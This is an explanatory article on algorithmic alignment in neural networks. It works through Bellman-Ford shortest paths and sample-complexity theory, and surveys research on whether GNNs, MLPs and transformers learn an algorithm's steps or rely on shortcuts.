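# Algorithmic alignment: do neural networks learn an algorithm's steps or rely on shortcuts and memorisation?

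## What would it mean for a neural network to have learned an algorithm?

An algorithm is a procedure that turns any valid input into the right output by a fixed sequence of small steps. Long division and the method a navigation app uses to find a route are both algorithms. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It starts out with no procedure, and training adjusts the weights until its outputs match a set of worked examples.

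Algorithmic alignment is a theory about when this kind of training suits an algorithmic problem. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, introduced it with a simple idea: if the wiring between a network's parts matches the wiring between an algorithm's steps, each part has only one easy step to learn, and the whole network should need fewer examples. (The word "alignment" here has nothing to do with fitting AI systems to human values.)

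The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* points out that classical algorithms keep working on inputs far larger than the examples their inventors had in mind, while neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data. A network that had learned an algorithm should have some of the algorithm's reliability. But networks can give right answers for other reasons, and it is hard to tell from the answers which reason applies.

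### Shortest paths, worked by hand

A graph is a set of points, or nodes, with links between them, or edges. Each edge can have a number attached, called its weight, such as the length of a road between two towns. The shortest-path problem is to find the lowest total weight of a path from a chosen source node to every other node.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, keeps one number per node: the cost of the best route so far. The source starts at 0 and every other node at infinity. Then the same update runs at all nodes at once, round after round:

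$$d_v^{(k)} = \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \left\{ d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv} \right\}$$

Here $d_v^{(k)}$ is node $v$'s distance after round $k$, and an edge joining $u$ to $v$ has weight $w_{uv}$. The minimum runs over $v$'s neighbours and $v$ itself, which together make up $\mathcal{N}(v)$. Setting $w_{vv} = 0$ lets a node keep its old distance if no neighbour gives a shorter one. A node's new distance is the smallest of its own old distance and, for each neighbour, the neighbour's old distance plus the weight of the edge between them.

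An example graph has four nodes, S, A, B and C, with S as the source. The edge weights are 4 for S–A, 1 for S–B, 2 for B–A and 1 for A–C.

| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Round 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| Round 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 1, only S has a finite distance, so A gets 4 and B gets 1. In round 2, A improves to 3 because the path through B has length 1 + 2. C gets its first finite distance in the same round, but this is calculated from A's old distance, so it is 4 + 1 = 5. In round 3, A's new distance brings C down to 3 + 1 = 4. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that round $k$ gives the length of the shortest path with at most $k$ edges. With four nodes, a path that never revisits a node has at most three edges, so three rounds are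 enough. Building an answer from answers to smaller versions of the same problem is called dynamic programming.

The rows of the table are the algorithm's trace, the record of its intermediate states. A diagram can show how the rows depend on one another, using four rows of four dots, one dot per number in the table, with an arrow wherever one number is used to compute another. C in round 3 has two incoming arrows, from C and A in the row above. A in round 2 has four, since every other node is its neighbour. The same twelve arrows connect each row to the next.

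This drawing is a computation graph. A neural network has one too. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the diagram with a dot for each component of the network and an arrow from one component to another whenever the first one's output is part of the second one's input. The components may be single artificial neurons or whole modules, which are learnable parts that a network reuses inside a larger fixed structure. (Some researchers who work on graphs use "computation graph" more narrowly, for the pattern of messages between nodes.) Xu and colleagues' idea amounts to comparing the algorithm's computation graph with the network's.

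### Four things a network could be doing

Suppose someone trains a network on shortest-path problems and then gives it this graph. If the network is carrying out the Bellman-Ford steps, its internal numbers should correspond, after some translation, to the rows of the table, including the one where C's value is temporarily 5.

The network could instead be running a different exact method. Dijkstra's algorithm also finds shortest paths, but it finishes nodes one at a time, always taking the nearest unfinished node next. From S, it has tentative distances of 4 for A and 1 for B. It finishes B, which lowers A's distance to 3, then finishes A, which gives C a distance of 4. Its final distances match Bellman-Ford's on this graph and on every other graph without negative costs, but its steps differ because C goes straight from infinity to 4 without ever holding a 5.

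A third possibility is a shortcut such as "take the path with the fewest edges and add up its costs". This rule gives the wrong answer for C (5, by the path S–A–C) and for A (4 instead of 3), but the right answer for B. If all edges cost the same, the path with the fewest edges always has the lowest cost, so a network trained only on such graphs could use the rule without making errors. Testing it on much larger graphs wouldn't expose the shortcut either if their edges also all cost the same.

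The network could instead have stored its training graphs in something like a lookup table. This is more plausible for tiny problems. Four nodes allow six possible edges, and if each edge is either missing or has a whole-number cost from 1 to 10, there are 11⁶ possible graphs, about 1.8 million. With ten nodes and 45 possible edges, there are more than 10⁴⁶, and a table can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A network that relies on memorisation alone has no basis for solving a new graph.

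Wrong answers can mislead too. A network that correctly carries out two rounds of Bellman-Ford and then stops will output 5 for C, as the fewest-edges rule does. They differ at A, where two rounds give 3 and the rule gives 4.

### Four kinds of network

The simplest architecture, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), takes the whole input as one long list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP has no built-in way to treat A and B as the same kind of thing, so it has to learn about each separately. An MLP with input slots for four nodes also can't accept a fifth. According to Xu and colleagues, an MLP has to learn the algorithm's entire loop at once to solve shortest paths.

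Deep Sets, an architecture for unordered collections, applies one small MLP to every object separately, adds up the results, and passes the total to a second MLP:

$$y = \text{MLP}_2\Big(\sum_{s} \text{MLP}_1(X_s)\Big)$$

Shuffling the objects $X_s$ doesn't change the sum, which suits a question like "how many of these are red?". But the first MLP processes each object separately, whereas shortest paths depend on how pairs of nodes connect.

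Graph neural networks (GNNs) build the pairs in. A GNN keeps a short list of numbers, a state, for each node, and updates all the states in rounds. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, breaks a round into three steps. A small MLP computes a message along each edge, an operation that ignores order (a sum, a maximum or a minimum) combines the messages arriving at each node, and another MLP works out the node's new state from its old state and the combined message:

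$$h_v^{(k)} = f_{\text{up}}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} f_{\text{msg}}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for whichever combining operation the designer has chosen. Each part of the Bellman-Ford update has a counterpart here. The state $h_v$ can hold the distance, the message MLP can add the edge's weight, and a minimum can select the shortest candidate distance. With the minimum built in, the network has to learn little more than addition, and because the same two MLPs serve every node, it accepts graphs of any size. It also needs enough rounds to match the algorithm, because information travels only one edge per round. A GNN with two rounds therefore cannot compute C's true distance on the example graph.

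Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, take a sequence of tokens as input. Tokens may be words, digits or the names of nodes, and each has its own state. In every layer, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant each token is to each other token, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives each token a weighted average of information from all of them. An MLP then processes each token's state separately. Joshi shows that this is message passing on a graph in which every token neighbours every other. Because of this generality, a transformer that reads "S–A 4, S–B 1" as text has to work out which nodes are neighbours, whereas a GNN receives the edges as part of its wiring. Attention's weighted average also comes close to a minimum only when nearly all the weight lands on the smallest item. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, however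 long the input.

Training is much the same for all four. A program generates random graphs, the reference algorithm (the known algorithm the network is compared with) supplies the correct distances, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Researchers then test the network on new graphs. If these come from the same generator, the test shows little more than whether the network has memorised its training graphs. Out-of-distribution tests use graphs that are larger or more densely connected, or that have different edge lengths. Nerem and colleagues note that a change in size is especially severe because a set of small graphs and a set of large ones have no members in common, and the usual statistical theory of generalisation no longer applies.

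### Three questions that come apart

The phrase "the network has learned Bellman-Ford" can refer to any of three things.

Saying that a network has learned an algorithm may be a claim about its architecture, for example that a GNN suits the algorithm. This is a claim about how easily training can find a solution, which the formal definition of algorithmic alignment quantifies. It is separate from what a network can express in principle. Xu and colleagues proved that for any GNN there is an MLP that can represent every function the GNN can, so MLPs are no less expressive. A suitable architecture also doesn't guarantee that any particular set of weights will work, since a GNN with random weights suits Bellman-Ford as well as a trained one does but gives useless answers.

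The claim that a network has learned an algorithm may be about its answers or about the steps behind them. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) call these effectiveness and faithfulness. Effectiveness is how well a network performs, measured by accuracy for example, and faithfulness is how closely its internal workings resemble those of the reference algorithm. They would expect a network faithful to Bellman-Ford to track cumulative distances in its hidden states and to contain some mechanism that selects the neighbour with the lowest total distance. They warn that even a network with near-perfect effectiveness may be unfaithful. A network that runs Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, is fully effective at shortest paths but unfaithful to Bellman-Ford, which most users would not mind. A network that simply picks the path with the fewest edges is more of a problem, because it can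 look just as effective until the edge weights vary.

A high score on familiar data therefore doesn't show which steps a network follows. The two exact algorithms above always produce one, the shortcut does when the data happen to favour it, and the lookup table does when test graphs repeat training graphs. Harder tests rule out some of these possibilities, but not all. In *MINAR*, He and colleagues describe a GNN that judged perfectly whether a node could be reached from the source, even on test graphs far larger than its training graphs. It did this by thresholding the node's shortest-path distance instead of running the separate search it was supposed to learn. On graphs without negative costs, no test of final answers can distinguish Bellman-Ford from Dijkstra's algorithm, because they always give the same answers.

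He, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this last point into a theorem in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They built two small systems of noisy on-off units, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain, whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way at a chosen delay. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials. They also trained 30 networks to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences don't by themselves show that the networks learned different procedures, since the same procedure can be spread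 over two units or four.

Many internal differences between networks don't affect whether they have learned the same algorithm. In a network of two purely linear layers, multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse changes the hidden values but not the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this freedom in detail. Similarly, a GNN could double every distance before taking the minimum and halve the result afterwards, and by any sensible standard it would still be running Bellman-Ford, in different units.

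Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a criterion that allows for such differences. A network implements an algorithm if there is a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. To check this on the worked graph, we could run the network on a second graph, identical except that edge S–B has weight 0, so that B's distance is 0 after round 1. We could then copy the numbers that supposedly hold B's distance into a run on the original graph and let that run finish. If the network implements Bellman-Ford, A should come out as 2 and C as 3. A network that uses the fewest-edges rule would still output 5 for C, since its path never touches B. Dijkstra's algorithm also predicts 2 and 3, so ruling it out requires checking something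 else, such as C's temporary value of 5.

Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which translations are allowed. An arbitrarily complicated translation can do the computing itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without limits on the translation, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. They also got a perfect score on this kind of intervention test from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Researchers therefore usually allow only simple translations, such as rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which a rotation was enough to reveal the expected intermediate variables. Researchers disagree about whether networks always store information in such a simple form.

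Even a strict comparison may show that more than one algorithm fits a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search over 56 logic formulas for "exactly one of these two inputs is true", in which four of the formulas fitted a small network trained to compute it.

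## How is algorithmic alignment defined and measured?

Xu and colleagues wanted to measure how well an architecture suits an algorithm. They couldn't use expressive power, because MLPs can represent everything that GNNs can. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) proved a much more general version of this point in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*. If a circuit of elementary operations, such as additions and maximums, computes a function to a given accuracy, almost any feedforward architecture can compute it to a similar accuracy, with a network whose size depends on the circuit's size. One of their examples is finding the shortest path between every pair of nodes in a graph of $k$ nodes, which takes about $k^3$ operations. They conclude that approximation power is "a baseline rather than a differentiator" between architectures.

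Xu and colleagues measured alignment by the number of training examples needed, because networks that can all represent an answer may still need very different amounts of data to learn it.

### Counting examples

Their count builds on PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"), a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let $g$ be the function to learn, such as the one that takes a graph to its shortest distances, and let $f$ be the function that a network computes after training on $M$ examples. Training succeeds if

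$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert < \epsilon\,\big] > 1-\delta$$

The test inputs $x$ come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the training examples. The tolerated error is $\epsilon$ and the tolerated failure rate is $\delta$. If $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the network has to come within 0.1 of the right distance on more than 95% of new graphs. (In the more usual version of PAC learning, $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a training set from which learning fails.) The sample complexity $\mathcal{C}_{\mathcal{A}}(g, \epsilon, \delta)$ is the smallest $M$ for which training succeeds. The subscript $\mathcal{A}$ stands for the network together with its training method, so the sample complexity of the same function can differ between networks.

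Now take a network that consists of $n$ modules, and choose a function $f_i$ for each module. These functions *generate* $g$ if the whole network computes $g$ once they take the modules' places. The network then algorithmically aligns with $g$, with value $M$, if

$$n \cdot \max_i\, \mathcal{C}_{\mathcal{A}_i}(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M$$

For a given choice of functions, the smallest $M$ is the number of modules multiplied by the sample complexity of the function that needs the most examples. A smaller $M$ means better alignment. If three modules need 100, 200 and 1,000 examples, $M$ is at least 3 × 1,000 = 3,000, even though the three figures add up to only 1,300. One hard step can therefore make a network poorly aligned even if all its other steps are easy. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) restates the definition with $M$ as the number of modules and $N$ as the number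 of examples.

### Bellman-Ford, module by module

The four-node graph with source S needs three rounds of Bellman-Ford. In the GNN that Xu and colleagues analysed, each round has its own message MLP, and one more MLP turns the final states into an answer, so there are $n = 4$ modules. All pairs of nodes share a round's MLP, so a larger graph needs more modules only if it has longer paths that require more rounds. Each message MLP only has to learn to add an edge's weight to a neighbour's distance. For A in round 2, this produces the candidate distances 4 (from S), 3 (from B), ∞ (from C) and 4 (A's own old distance).

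The match is looser than it looks, because this GNN adds its messages up, whereas Bellman-Ford takes their minimum. Jegelka puts the two updates side by side and notes that the GNN can simulate the algorithm if its aggregation approximates the Bellman-Ford update. One way to get a minimum out of a sum is to use exponentials:

$$\min_i a_i \approx -\frac{1}{c} \log \sum_i e^{-c\, a_i}$$

For A's four candidates, $c = 1$ gives 2.45 and $c = 10$ gives 2.99999. But the modules have to learn exponentials and a logarithm as well as an addition, which raises $M$. A GNN with a built-in minimum doesn't have to learn the exponentials or the logarithm, and this matters even more when test graphs go beyond the training range.

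A plain MLP is a single module, so $n = 1$ and $f_1$ has to be $g$ itself. An MLP can still satisfy the definition, but $M$ is now the sample complexity of the entire algorithm. To prove that an MLP can imitate a GNN, Xu and colleagues constructed one with a separate copy of the message module for every ordered pair of nodes in every round, including each node's pairing with itself. This takes 48 copies for four nodes and three rounds, and 900 for ten nodes and nine rounds, whereas the GNN in the second case has nine message modules. The MLP's architecture doesn't force the copies to be equal, so it has to learn each one from the examples.

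### Why a loop is costly to learn

Putting a value on $M$ requires the sample complexity of a single module. Xu and colleagues adapted a result from Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. It concerns two-layer MLPs that are overparameterised, meaning that they have far more weights than they need to fit the training data. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, trains them from random starting values. The result covers functions with $m$ outputs in which output $i$ has the form

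$$g(x)^{(i)} = \sum_{j} \alpha_j^{(i)} \big(\beta_j^{(i)\top} x\big)^{p_j^{(i)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of input numbers. Each term takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $\beta_j$, raises it to a power $p_j$ (either 1 or an even number) and multiplies the result by $\alpha_j$. The bound depends on a sum $s_i$ over the terms of output $i$. Without the superscripts, it is

$$s_i = \sum_j \lVert\beta_j\rVert^{p_j}\, |\alpha_j|\, p_j$$

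The length $\lVert\beta_j\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The sample complexity is then at most some constant times

$$\frac{m^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{m}{\delta} + \max_i s_i\Big)$$ The original result was for a single output. Xu and colleagues extended it by allowing each of the $m$ outputs an error of only $\epsilon/m$ and a failure rate of only $\delta/m$. Halving the tolerated error therefore quadruples the bound, and doubling the number of outputs raises it at least fourfold if the rest stays the same.

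Only the sum over $j$ depends on the function, and it is easy to work out by hand. In these examples every object is a single number.

| Function | Value of the sum |
|---|---|
| Distance plus edge weight | 1.4 |
| Squared difference of two objects | 4 |
| Square of the total of 100 objects | 200 |
| Squared differences over all ordered pairs of 10 objects, added up | 360 |
| The same for 100 objects | 39,600 |

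For the squared difference of two objects, the weights in $\beta$ are 1 and −1, so its squared length is 2, and multiplying by the power gives 4. Each further pair adds another 4. A loop over many objects is therefore hard for an MLP to learn, because either the number of terms grows, as in the last two rows, or a single term must combine many inputs, which makes its $\beta$ longer. A GNN's module needs to learn the squared difference only once, and the network then applies it to every pair.

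How the input is presented can matter as much as the architecture. Finding the gap between the largest and smallest of 100 numbers normally takes a loop. Xu and colleagues point out that if the numbers are already sorted, the answer is the last minus the first, and the sum is only 1.4.

The formula covers the addition in the Bellman-Ford update but not an exact minimum, because a minimum has a kink where two candidates are equal and polynomials are smooth. It also gives only an upper bound, so a high value doesn't prove that an MLP needs that many examples. Xu and colleagues cite the theorem to show that for-loops have a large sample complexity, but it doesn't prove this.

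### Limits of the measure

Calculating $M$ requires an algorithm to divide among the modules, so the measure is of little use for a task like recognising a face, which has no agreed list of steps. Xu and colleagues considered only tasks that have an exact algorithm with a clear structure, and left approximate methods to future work.

Even a known algorithm can be divided into steps in many ways, and finding the division with the smallest $M$ is generally hard. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to Kolmogorov complexity, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No general procedure can calculate that length, but any program that outputs the string puts an upper limit on it. Similarly, any workable division of an algorithm puts an upper limit on the smallest $M$, and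 Jegelka notes that a division with an acceptable sample complexity may be enough. It is harder to show that a network and a task are misaligned, because a high $M$ may only mean that the division is a poor one.

Shortest paths show how much freedom there is in choosing a procedure. Xu and colleagues describe a second one, which runs Bellman-Ford forwards from the source and backwards from the target at the same time, then finds the node where the two distances have the smallest total. For the route from S to C in the four-node graph, two rounds give forward distances of 0, 3, 1 and 5 for S, A, B and C, and backward distances of 5, 1, 3 and 0. The totals are 5, 4, 4 and 5, and the smallest, 4, is the correct answer. This takes one round fewer than ordinary Bellman-Ford because the last step combines information from every node. Fewer rounds mean fewer modules, but each module has two outputs,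 so by the formula above $M$ may well be larger.

Xu and colleagues used this procedure to explain why GNNs with four rounds did almost as well as those with seven on a task where Bellman-Ford needs seven. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't look inside the networks to see which procedure, if either, was running. Because researchers have so much freedom in choosing the steps, they can fit the theory to many results after the fact.

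$M$ also doesn't predict which weights training will find. A low value means that suitable module functions exist and that each would be easy to learn by itself. To extend this to a guarantee for the whole network, Xu and colleagues assumed that the modules train one after another, with correct intermediate values as labels. Ordinary training supplies only the final answers, so the modules can learn other functions that fit those answers equally well. Because the definition draws training and test inputs from the same distribution, a low $M$ also gives no guarantee for graphs larger than those used in training.

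### Later definitions

Li, Zhang and Xu (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, applied algorithmic alignment to training data with wrong labels. They treated the errors as a second function and compared the architecture's alignment with each function. They hypothesised that a network resists noise better if its architecture aligns more closely with the true function than with the noise. They measured this resistance by training a linear model on the network's internal representations, using a small set of correct labels, and recording the linear model's accuracy. They found theoretical and experimental support for the hypothesis across several architectures.

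Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, objected that the link between GNNs and dynamic programming had rested on a single example, Bellman-Ford. A general link is hard to state because the arithmetic differs: GNNs add and multiply real numbers, while path-finding algorithms add distances and take minimums. They proposed a diagram that leaves the arithmetic open. Its arrows connect four sets (inputs, arguments, messages and outputs) and represent three operations. The first copies inputs into the arguments of each message, the second combines those arguments to form the message, and the third merges the messages that arrive at the same destination. In Bellman-Ford, these operations place a node's distance beside the weight of an outgoing edge, add the two, and take the minimum at the receiving node. A GNN computes its messages with the help of an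 MLP and usually merges them by taking a sum or a maximum. Aligning a network with an algorithm then means making their diagrams match.

This approach also reveals mismatches that the Bellman-Ford example doesn't show. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, stores a distance for every pair and repeatedly checks whether a detour through a third node would be shorter. Each check involves three nodes, but a standard GNN message involves only two. Dudzik and Veličković therefore built a GNN with a message for every triple of nodes and tested it on six tasks from CLRS, a benchmark of classical algorithms. Its average out-of-distribution score was 39.4%, compared with 35.2% for the standard design. A version with smaller hidden layers still scored 36.2%, so larger modules can't account for the gain, although this version also processed many more messages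 than the standard design. On 27 tasks with a stronger base network, the new design raised scores by about four points on algorithms that centre on edges and one point on the others, which fits the theory.

However, the score on Floyd-Warshall itself rose only from 7.5% to 9.0%, so a matching diagram was far from enough for the network to learn the algorithm. The diagrams also have no equivalent of $M$, so they show whether the parts fit together but not how many examples training would take.

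Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, define alignment by what is inside a trained network rather than by its architecture. They study distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one that already does the task. They consider algorithms that store one bit per node and update it for $l$ rounds. The update rule is a decision tree, which asks a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the current bits. The small network is a GNN, and they prove that its repeated structure is useful. The size of a single decision tree that checks whether two nodes are within two edges of each other must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of nodes, while the rule that a GNN would repeat stays small.

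Their new condition applies to the large network. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of its hidden values on input $x$, and let $z$ be a fragment of the rule, consisting of one series of questions and answers that starts at the top of the tree. Running the algorithm with only this fragment as its rule gives an output $\mathcal{A}^l[z](x)$. The network satisfies *local-iteration alignment* if, for every such fragment, there is a list of weights $w$ with length at most $\tau$ such that

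$$\langle w, \varphi(x)\rangle = \mathcal{A}^l[z](x) \quad \text{for all inputs } x$$

In other words, a weighted sum of the hidden values has to reproduce the output of each simplified algorithm. Unlike $M$, this is a property of the trained weights, so two networks with the same architecture can differ on it. It is still weaker than carrying out the algorithm, because the hidden values may contain information that the network never uses.

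If the condition holds, Le and Weber's method is guaranteed to produce an accurate GNN, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Their experiments used six-node graphs. Weighted sums reproduced the fragments' outputs with test errors between 0.06 and 0.33 when $w$ could have any length, and the errors were about four to nine times larger when its length was tightly limited. Because the definition limits $w$, these results only partly support it. A simplified version of the method turned large networks with perfect accuracy into GNNs with about 75% accuracy for rules two questions deep and about 90% for rules three questions deep.

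Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish a network's structure from the meaning of its weights. A *generic* interpretation holds for any weights, such as a description of an architecture as a series of algorithm steps. A *specific* interpretation identifies the algorithm that a network's particular weights carry out. Even when an architecture matches an algorithm, ordinary training can produce weights with no clear relation to that algorithm. They call this problem the algorithmic alignment gap.

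Their remedy is to start from weights that implement an algorithm exactly and to limit how far training can move them. For classifying images of textures, they chose the scattering transform, a fixed sequence of filters, absolute values and averages that summarises the patterns in an image. They proved a bound on the difference between training error and error on new images. The bound is roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt{M}$, where $R$ is the maximum distance from the starting weights and $M$ now stands for the number of training images, so letting the weights move twice as far requires about four times as many images for the same guarantee. In tests on four datasets, networks that started from the scattering transform did best when training images were very scarce. On the dataset that least resembled textures, a rival design overtook them as the number of images grew.

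The distance between a network's initial and trained weights is only a rough measure of whether it still implements the algorithm, since large changes in two layers can cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also checked the trained filters directly and found that they still resembled the originals. But the method requires someone to write the algorithm into the weights before training. If a network starts from random weights, the distance they move can't show which algorithm, if any, it has learned.

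## Does an aligned network need fewer training examples?

The alignment value $M$ describes modules that each learn their own step, so it doesn't establish whether a whole network can learn the whole task from $M$ examples. Xu and colleagues proved that it can under an artificial kind of training, then ran four experiments to test whether the same pattern appears under ordinary training.

### The theorem and its assumptions

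Suppose a network aligns with a function $g$ with value $M$, for a tolerated error $\epsilon$ and failure rate $\delta$. By Theorem 3.6 in the original paper, the network can then learn $g$ from $M$ examples, with error and failure rate at most constant multiples of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

Two of the theorem's three assumptions limit how much a trained module's output can change. Training must be stable, meaning that if the inputs in a module's training set shift slightly and the labels stay the same, the trained module's output at any point shifts by at most $L_0$ times the largest input shift. The trained modules must also be Lipschitz, so changing a module's input changes its output by at most $L_1$ times as much.

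The remaining assumption is that the modules train one at a time, in order, using the reference algorithm's correct results for each step as labels. A later module's inputs come from the trained modules before it, including any errors they make. For Bellman-Ford on the earlier four-node graph, the round 2 module would train on labels that reflect C's temporary distance of 5 before the round 3 module began training.

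The proof follows the error from module to module. Each module adds an error of its own, passes on the error in its input, and has also trained on slightly wrong inputs. If $e_k$ is the error after module $k$, then, leaving aside the adding up of messages from several neighbours,

$$e_k \le (L_0 + L_1)\, e_{k-1} + \epsilon$$

If both constants are 1, the bound is $\epsilon$ after one module, $3\epsilon$ after two, $7\epsilon$ after three and $255\epsilon$ after eight. Xu and colleagues treat such factors as constants. This is valid for a network of fixed depth, but the guarantee can be weak for an algorithm with many rounds.

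Ordinary end-to-end training has no step labels and adjusts all the modules at once. It doesn't guarantee the other two conditions either, although a trained network may satisfy them with reasonable constants. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that step labels aren't available in practice and left the analysis of end-to-end training to future work.

### Squared differences, worked by hand

Xu and colleagues compared a GNN with a plain MLP on a simple task, adding up the squared differences between all pairs of objects. For ten single numbers, the part of the sample-complexity bound that depends on the function is 4 for the GNN's message module, which learns one squared difference, and 360 for the MLP, which has to learn all 90 ordered pairs. For $\ell$ objects the ratio is $\ell(\ell-1)$, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. The bound also contains a logarithmic term,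 which with $\delta = 0.05$ adds about 3 to both figures and lowers the ratio for ten objects from 90 to about 52.

This calculation compares only upper bounds, and it also depends on how errors add up. A GNN that sums 90 learned terms may also sum 90 small errors. Xu and colleagues leave this out because they argue that errors build up in the MLP too, but the MLP's bound already applies to the error in the total. If all 90 of the GNN's errors had the same sign, its module would have to be 90 times more accurate. By the same formula, that would take 8,100 times as many examples, which would more than cancel the advantage. In practice, errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and every ten-object example with step labels gives the GNN's module 90 pairs to learn from.

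Measurements are more convincing than the bounds. In *Graph Neural Networks for Wireless Communications*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the theorem to derive a gap of order $n^2$ for algorithms that pass messages between $n$ nodes. They tested it on interfering pairs of transmitters and receivers, where the network has to choose transmission powers that maximise the total data rate.

With ten pairs, a GNN with 20 training examples did about as well as an MLP with 2,000, and a GNN with 40 did about as well as an MLP with 4,000. With twenty pairs, the MLP needed 16,000 and 64,000 examples to match the same two GNNs. The MLP needed 100 times as many examples as the GNN for ten pairs, and 800 to 1,600 times as many for twenty. Shen and colleagues describe this as roughly the predicted order, but under an $n^2$ law, doubling the number of pairs should multiply the ratio by four, and here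 it grew by a factor of eight to sixteen. They had also tailored the GNN to the task, for example by having it take the maximum of the incoming messages. The GNN's advantage is large and appeared without any step labels, but the theory predicts its size only loosely.

### What step labels are worth

In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) turned training on single steps into a method with a much stronger guarantee. They wrote each algorithm as a list of small instructions on bits, trained a group of MLPs on that list, and used the group's average output as the update rule of a GNN. After every update, the network rounds each value to 0 or 1, which removes small errors before they build up.

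For Bellman-Ford, this network provably makes no errors, with high probability, on graphs within set limits. The required training set grows in proportion to the number of bits per variable and to the square of the largest number of neighbours a node can have. One more bit per variable is enough to double the permitted number of nodes. In an earlier method for feedforward networks, the number of instructions needed grows at least in proportion to the number of nodes.

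The proof assumes infinitely wide MLPs, and even small problems may require thousands of MLPs. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could therefore run experiments only on message flooding, in which nodes pass a message on until every node has it. Their training data also spell out the algorithm instruction by instruction, so the network doesn't have to infer the algorithm from worked examples.

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) analysed a problem related to how much worse a learner does when it sees only final answers. In their problem, one unknown rule runs $T$ times. At each step the rule reads the input and everything it has produced so far, then adds one bit. The last bit is the answer. They measured the variety of possible rules by the VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs for which every combination of yes-or-no answers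 matches some rule.

When a learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to $D \times T$, and for some sets of rules it does grow that fast. For those sets, any learning method given fewer than $DT/2$ examples (500 when $D = 10$ and $T = 100$) has, for at least one rule, at least an 80% chance of being wrong on a quarter or more of new inputs. When the learner sees every step, the number grows only with $D \log T$.

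In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the logarithm by proving that the number of step-labelled examples needn't grow with $T$ if $D$ is finite. They also proved that with final answers only, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in $T$, depending on the set of rules. These results require the same rule at every step. If each step has its own rule, the number of examples grows in proportion to $T$ even with step labels. This is consistent with the definition of $M$, which includes the number of modules as a factor.

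*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) bounds how many more examples a learner needs when it sees only final answers. To reach error $\epsilon$, it needs at most $40T/\epsilon$ times the number of step-labelled examples (plus one) that would reach the smaller error $\epsilon/24$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For ten steps and an error of 0.1, the multiplier is 4,000. In the proof, the learner tries every possible way of filling in the missing steps, then uses new examples to pick a good result. Ten examples with ten missing bits each give $2^{100}$ possibilities, so no real computer could do this. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that learning from final answers can be computationally infeasible in cases where learning from full sequences is practical.

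These results are about ideal learners, so a GNN trained by gradient descent may do better or worse than they suggest on a particular algorithm. They do show that the theorem's assumption about step labels matters, but evidence about end-to-end training has to come from experiments.

### Four tasks of increasing difficulty

Xu and colleagues tuned every network until it fitted its training set perfectly, so differences in test accuracy reflect how well the networks generalised, not whether they could represent or fit the answers. The same generator produced the training and test examples.

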